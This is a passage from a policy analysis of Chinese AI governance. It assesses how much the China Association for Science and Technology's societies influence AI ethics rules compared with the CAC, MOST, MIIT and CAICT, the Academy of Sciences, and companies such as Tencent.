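Chinese scholars and officials make a reasonable argument for giving societies a larger role. Wang Shuqin, a professor at Capital Normal University, told the 2025 forum that regulation inevitably lags behind technology, so professionals need moral self-discipline in areas that clear rules don't yet cover. When the 16 societies launched their initiative, Liang Zheng, who directs an AI governance centre at Tsinghua, said that scientific groups have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University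 of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects the new ethics society to bring academic research and governance practice together.

Supporters of the initiative also describe scientific associations as professional and neutral. The societies have expertise that officials need, but their neutrality is more doubtful because they must follow CAST's leadership, and CAST follows the Party's. The boycott alone doesn't show whether they are neutral, since researchers outside China objected to the same rule. CAST's decision to keep its measures after the organisers had corrected the rule looks more political.

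In AI ethics, the government has usually acted before the societies finished their work. CAAI appointed Chen almost three years before the state committee issued its norms, so it had a good opportunity to shape them. The ministries issued binding review rules in 2023 and 2026, both before the national ethics society opened. The guidelines that societies now write on ethics review mostly fill in details of a system that ministries designed.

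Yang and colleagues (2026), scholars at the CAST–Fudan institute, argue in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* that ethical principles are inherently weak at changing conduct because they lack the binding force of law. Institutions try to compensate by issuing principles on their own authority, lawmakers by writing them into law, and engineers by building them into code. Yang and colleagues also warn that excessive regulation can stifle innovation, so their argument leaves some room for voluntary norms.

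Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, recommended combining ethics, law and policy, extending regulation in stages as AI advances, and leaving room for public debate among stakeholders. CAST's societies could be useful in such a system, even if they rarely act first, because they can bring engineers, doctors and philosophers together and try out standards before a ministry makes them compulsory.

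AI agents would be a good test of this argument. Cui's question about who is responsible for an agent's decisions is partly technical, since an investigator needs to know which agent did what and on whose instructions. A computing or AI society could publish a standard for the records that agents must keep and test it with several companies. If MIIT later adopted its requirements, the societies would have a clear example of a norm that preceded government regulation.

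## CAST compared with the ministries, the Academy of Sciences and industry

CAST's societies already have a rival on AI agents, the national standards committee TC260. By spring 2026, TC260 had identified 11 security threats from agents and proposed eight new standards in a 90-page report, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Ministries, a state think tank and companies have also moved faster than CAST in other parts of AI governance, and there is more evidence of what they changed.

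### MOST and its expert committees

MOST took an early lead in AI ethics through a committee of outside experts. In June 2019 the committee published eight governance principles, including respect for privacy, safe and controllable AI, and "agile governance", according to *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The same committee issued the ethical norms of September 2021.

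Its chair was Xue Lan, who leads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University and advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, of CAS's Institute of Automation, is a member. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies both men by these posts and does not connect them with a CAST society. Some members may well belong to one, but there is no sign that CAST or a society nominated them.

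MOST's clearest success is the 2022 Opinions on ethics, which were based on a draft it released in July 2021. This is good evidence that policy drew on MOST's text. The committee's principle of "controllable" AI is much weaker evidence of influence. Later rules use similar language, but Xi Jinping had already called for controllable AI in a 2018 speech.

On 30 November 2026, three days after CAST's new ethics society opened, MOST published ethics guidelines for robot research and development. The AI ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee drafted them, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A similar subject worried Chen Xiaoping when CAAI asked him to draft its own guidelines in 2018.

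The robot guidelines are fairly specific. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reported that a robot must carry a clear sign that it is a robot, and that people must be able to pause or stop it. Developers of companion robots must assess whether users could become attached and find it hard to leave, and build in a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment, so a toy company that judges its robot by children's daily play time would need a different measure of success.

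Neither Xinhua report mentions a penalty, and the guidelines are too new to have changed any products. It is unclear whether Chen or other CAAI members advised the subcommittee.

### The CAC's regulations

The CAC's partners on its main AI rules have varied:

- **Recommendation algorithms (2021):** MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator.
- **Deep synthesis (2022):** MIIT and the public security ministry.
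- **Generative AI (2023):** the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT, MOST, the education and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator.
- **Labels on AI-generated content (2025):** MIIT, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator.
- **AI companions (2026):** the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator.

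CAST signed none of them. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists the issuers of the first two, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) lists those of the third. A translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the issuers of the companion rules. In September 2021, the CAC also released general guidance on algorithms with eight other Party and government bodies, including MOST and the education ministry but not CAST.

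The regulation on recommendation algorithms shows what a co-signer can achieve. The CAC issued the first draft alone, but the market regulator, which enforces antitrust law, also signed the final version. That version added a clause barring companies from using algorithms for unfair competition, and Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely requested it. CAST also signed the ethics review rules, but no clause in them can be traced to it in the same way.

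CAST's members could still have influenced the CAC's rules as individuals. A CAC bureau drafts a regulation and circulates it to other bureaus, then to other ministries. The CAC publishes the draft for comment and consults the ministries again before issuing the final text. More than a hundred experts may advise on one regulation, and officials sometimes ask an adviser to write part of it. The CAC does not always publish the advisers' names, so an engineer from the computing society could have written a passage without being publicly named, though the CAC, not CAST, would have chosen that engineer.

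### How the algorithm registry works

The CAC's main source of assigned power over AI companies is the algorithm registry, which the 2021 regulation created. For example, a company that launches a short-video app whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion must file the algorithm's name, type and use within ten working days, along with its own assessment of the algorithm's security. In its user manual, the CAC also requests further details, including the datasets used in training and whether the input data contain biometric or identity information. The CAC publishes a short version of the filing and keeps the rest private. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, because each covers a different algorithm.

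At first the registry mainly gathered information. After chatbots became popular in 2023, regulators began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough, so registration became more like a licence. A draft standard from October 2023 set out tests for generative models, including a requirement that over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. CAST has no comparable way to hold back a product.

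There is also some evidence that the 2021 regulation changed companies' conduct. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into food-delivery drivers who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by algorithms. Advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that it included protections for workers because of the resulting outcry. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. In its registry filing, the platform Meituan claimed to calculate four delivery times and use the longest.

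The regulation was only one cause of the changes. The platforms had already made small changes after the article came out, and two other government documents had addressed delivery algorithms in July 2021, before the CAC published its draft. Sheehan also notes anecdotal evidence that drivers' working conditions remained gruelling. Even so, this case is better evidence that AI companies changed their conduct than anything CAST's ethics work has produced.

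The CAC also guides non-binding texts, such as the 2025 version of China's AI safety governance framework, which offers regulators a way to categorise and grade risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the framework could preview future technical standards. TC260 had released a third version by September 2026, according to Concordia AI.

### MIIT and its think tank

MIIT has signed all five CAC regulations. Much of MIIT's technical influence comes through CAICT. CAICT is also the de facto leader of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which was created in 2017 and is a consortium of companies, universities and government bodies.

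In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led it, with Zhejiang University and a CAS institute as partners. The committee studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their right to choose. It also wrote technical requirements for news recommendation systems, and by 2020 the alliance was offering companies an official certification based on those requirements.

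The CAC's 2021 regulation later gave users the right to switch recommendations off. This looks like a more concrete version of the pledge's right to choose, but the CAC had also included such a right in a 2019 regulation on online content. The committee's work is stronger evidence that it had access to the CAC than that it wrote any of the rules, since the CAC had asked CAICT's alliance for help well before writing them. No public account shows the CAC asking a CAST society for similar help.

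CAICT also tests models. In November 2025 it released a 58-page report on AI safety that published its security results for coding models in full for the first time, according to AI Safety in China. It then launched a new round of evaluations (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July 2026 to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

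CAICT has moved quickly on ethics review too. After MIIT issued the 2026 rules, CAICT and a state electronics standards institute announced plans for standards on risk assessment, ethics committees, service centres and reviewers' skills. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT also signalled that it would explore opening a review service centre. CAST's societies could also write standards and run a service centre, but CAICT is ahead of them.

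### The Academy of Sciences

CAS is in some ways the fairest comparison for CAST. Both represent science more than regulation, both signed the ethics review rules, and neither has been given power over AI companies. But CAS employs researchers and runs laboratories, so it can offer regulators technical work. For example, a CAS institute helped lead the 2019 committee on online content.

Zeng Yi is an example of how influential a scientist at the Academy of Sciences can be. He sits on MOST's committee, has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI, and has briefed the Security Council. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety.

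In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a body with the same name in Chinese. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and it represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The shared name suggests that Zeng was close to the planning. But the idea may not have been his, because several groups were competing to form such a body, and Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua, not CAS, as its centre.

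The influence of Zeng's work is also not necessarily the influence of CAS as an organisation. Sun Ping, whose research on delivery workers informed the *Renwu* article, may not have been at CAS. Sheehan's 2024 paper places her there, but his 2023 paper places her at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a separate body. If the 2023 paper is right, CAS deserves no credit for the worker protections.

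### How Tencent renamed deepfakes

Companies can't sign regulations, but the best example of wording that can be traced to its source comes from Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report on AI-generated media, arguing that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised the technology and proposing the more neutral term "deep synthesis". That term had never appeared in Chinese state media.

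In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still used the term "deepfakes" when it called for rules on them. The CAC's draft regulation, published in January 2022, used "deep synthesis" in its title and did not use "deepfake" anywhere. "Deep synthesis" was an unusual term, its origin is public and it appeared well before the draft, so coincidence is very unlikely. How the term reached the drafters is less clear. Tencent may have lobbied them, or they may have picked it up from the wider debate.

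Tencent may not have got what it wanted. Its report covered many uses of AI besides face-swapping, and the regulation covered many of them too, including AI-generated text. Sheehan suggests that the report may have helped make the regulation broader but milder.

Industry may also have influenced the 2026 rules on AI companions. The draft required a human to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final requirement is easier to carry out at scale, but regulators could have made the change without being lobbied.

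Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed safety commitments released by the CAICT-led alliance rather than a CAST society. These were a domestic counterpart to the pledges AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. The effects of the Chinese commitments are unclear, but they come from the organisations that build the models.

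### The four tests side by side

| Organisation | Formal role | Assigned power | Traceable text | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Leads the main rules on AI services | Runs the algorithm registry | Strong: drafts the rules | Delivery platforms adjusted their algorithms |
| MOST | Led the 2023 ethics review rules; co-signs some CAC rules | Coordinates ethics oversight | Strong: drafted the basis of the 2022 Opinions | Little public evidence |
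| MIIT and CAICT | MIIT leads AI ethics review and co-signs CAC rules | MIIT helps set the high-risk list | Strong for MIIT; suggestive for CAICT | Companies signed commitments; effects unclear |
| CAS | Co-signs ethics review rules | None over AI companies | Suggestive, through individual scientists | Not shown |
| Companies | None | None over other companies | Strong: Tencent's "deep synthesis" | Control their own products |
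| CAST | Co-signs ethics review rules | None over AI companies | None found | Boycott probably deterred some researchers from NeurIPS |

CAST's entry under traceable text is blank, which may be partly because it gives advice in private. But CAS and CAICT may also advise in private, and both have still left some traceable text.

### What outside studies say about CAST

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A real-world change, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology affect how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then debate solutions in a "world of ideas", and Party and government bodies turn some of those ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. CAST could in theory matter in the last two layers, because it represents scientists and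 is also an official body.

Sheehan calls the CAC the clear leader among government bodies, followed by MOST, and expects MIIT's role to grow. Outside the ministries, he singles out CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The scholars he names are Zhang Linghan, Sun Ping, Liang Zheng and Xue Lan. Neither of his papers mentions CAST or its societies, nor does Singer and colleagues' study of CnAISDA.

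The three studies' silence on CAST is weak evidence about its influence on ethics review, because none of them was designed to find such influence. Sheehan's 2024 paper deals only with two CAC regulations, in which CAST had no formal role. Singer and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks and international talks. The 2023 paper covers ethics documents, including the 2022 Opinions, but it came out two months before the date on the first ethics review rules that CAST signed. The silence is stronger evidence about the CAC's regulations, because Sheehan traced provisions in them to a magazine, a company and several academics, and would have had reason to mention a scientific society if he had found one.

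Concordia AI's newsletter is a better source on CAST's role in ethics review because it covered the 2026 rules directly. It attributed the rules to MIIT and "nine other institutions" without naming CAST, and named CAICT and the electronics standards institute as the bodies working on the details.

Chinese analyses differ on how much ethics review matters. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace the regulatory system from the rules on recommendation algorithms to those on AI companions, which puts the CAC at its centre. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), from the same firm, instead describe ethics review as the foundation for rules on chatbots, virtual humans and robots. If they are right, the ethics review rules that CAST signed are more important than they appear in an account centred on CAC regulations.

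Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical about the influence of experts in general. It argues that academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have little effect on policy, while the CAC works through TC260. That may be too pessimistic, given that the 2021 regulation drew on sociologists' research. But if it is even partly true, a scientific society needs access to the drafters as well as good ideas to influence policy, and CAICT has had that access since at least 2019.

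### One scientist, several posts

The same people often work with several of these organisations, although the comparison treats them as separate. Mei Hong heads the new ethics society and is a member of CAS. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, one of the scholars on Sheehan's list, spoke at the launch of the CAST societies' initiative.

A researcher at a CAS institute might also chair a committee of the AI society and sit on a MOST panel. If she persuaded the panel that companion robots need an emergency stop button, and MOST adopted the idea, then CAS, CAST and MOST could all claim credit for one person's argument.

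Knowing what each organisation contributed would help to divide the credit. If the society had brought together the engineers who tested the button and published their results, it would deserve a good share of the credit, even if the researcher presented the idea under another of her titles. If MOST had invited her because of her research at CAS, her post in the society would have made little difference. For real rules, outsiders rarely know enough about the meetings to tell these cases apart. Some of CAST's influence may therefore be credited to MOST or CAS, and some of theirs to CAST's societies.
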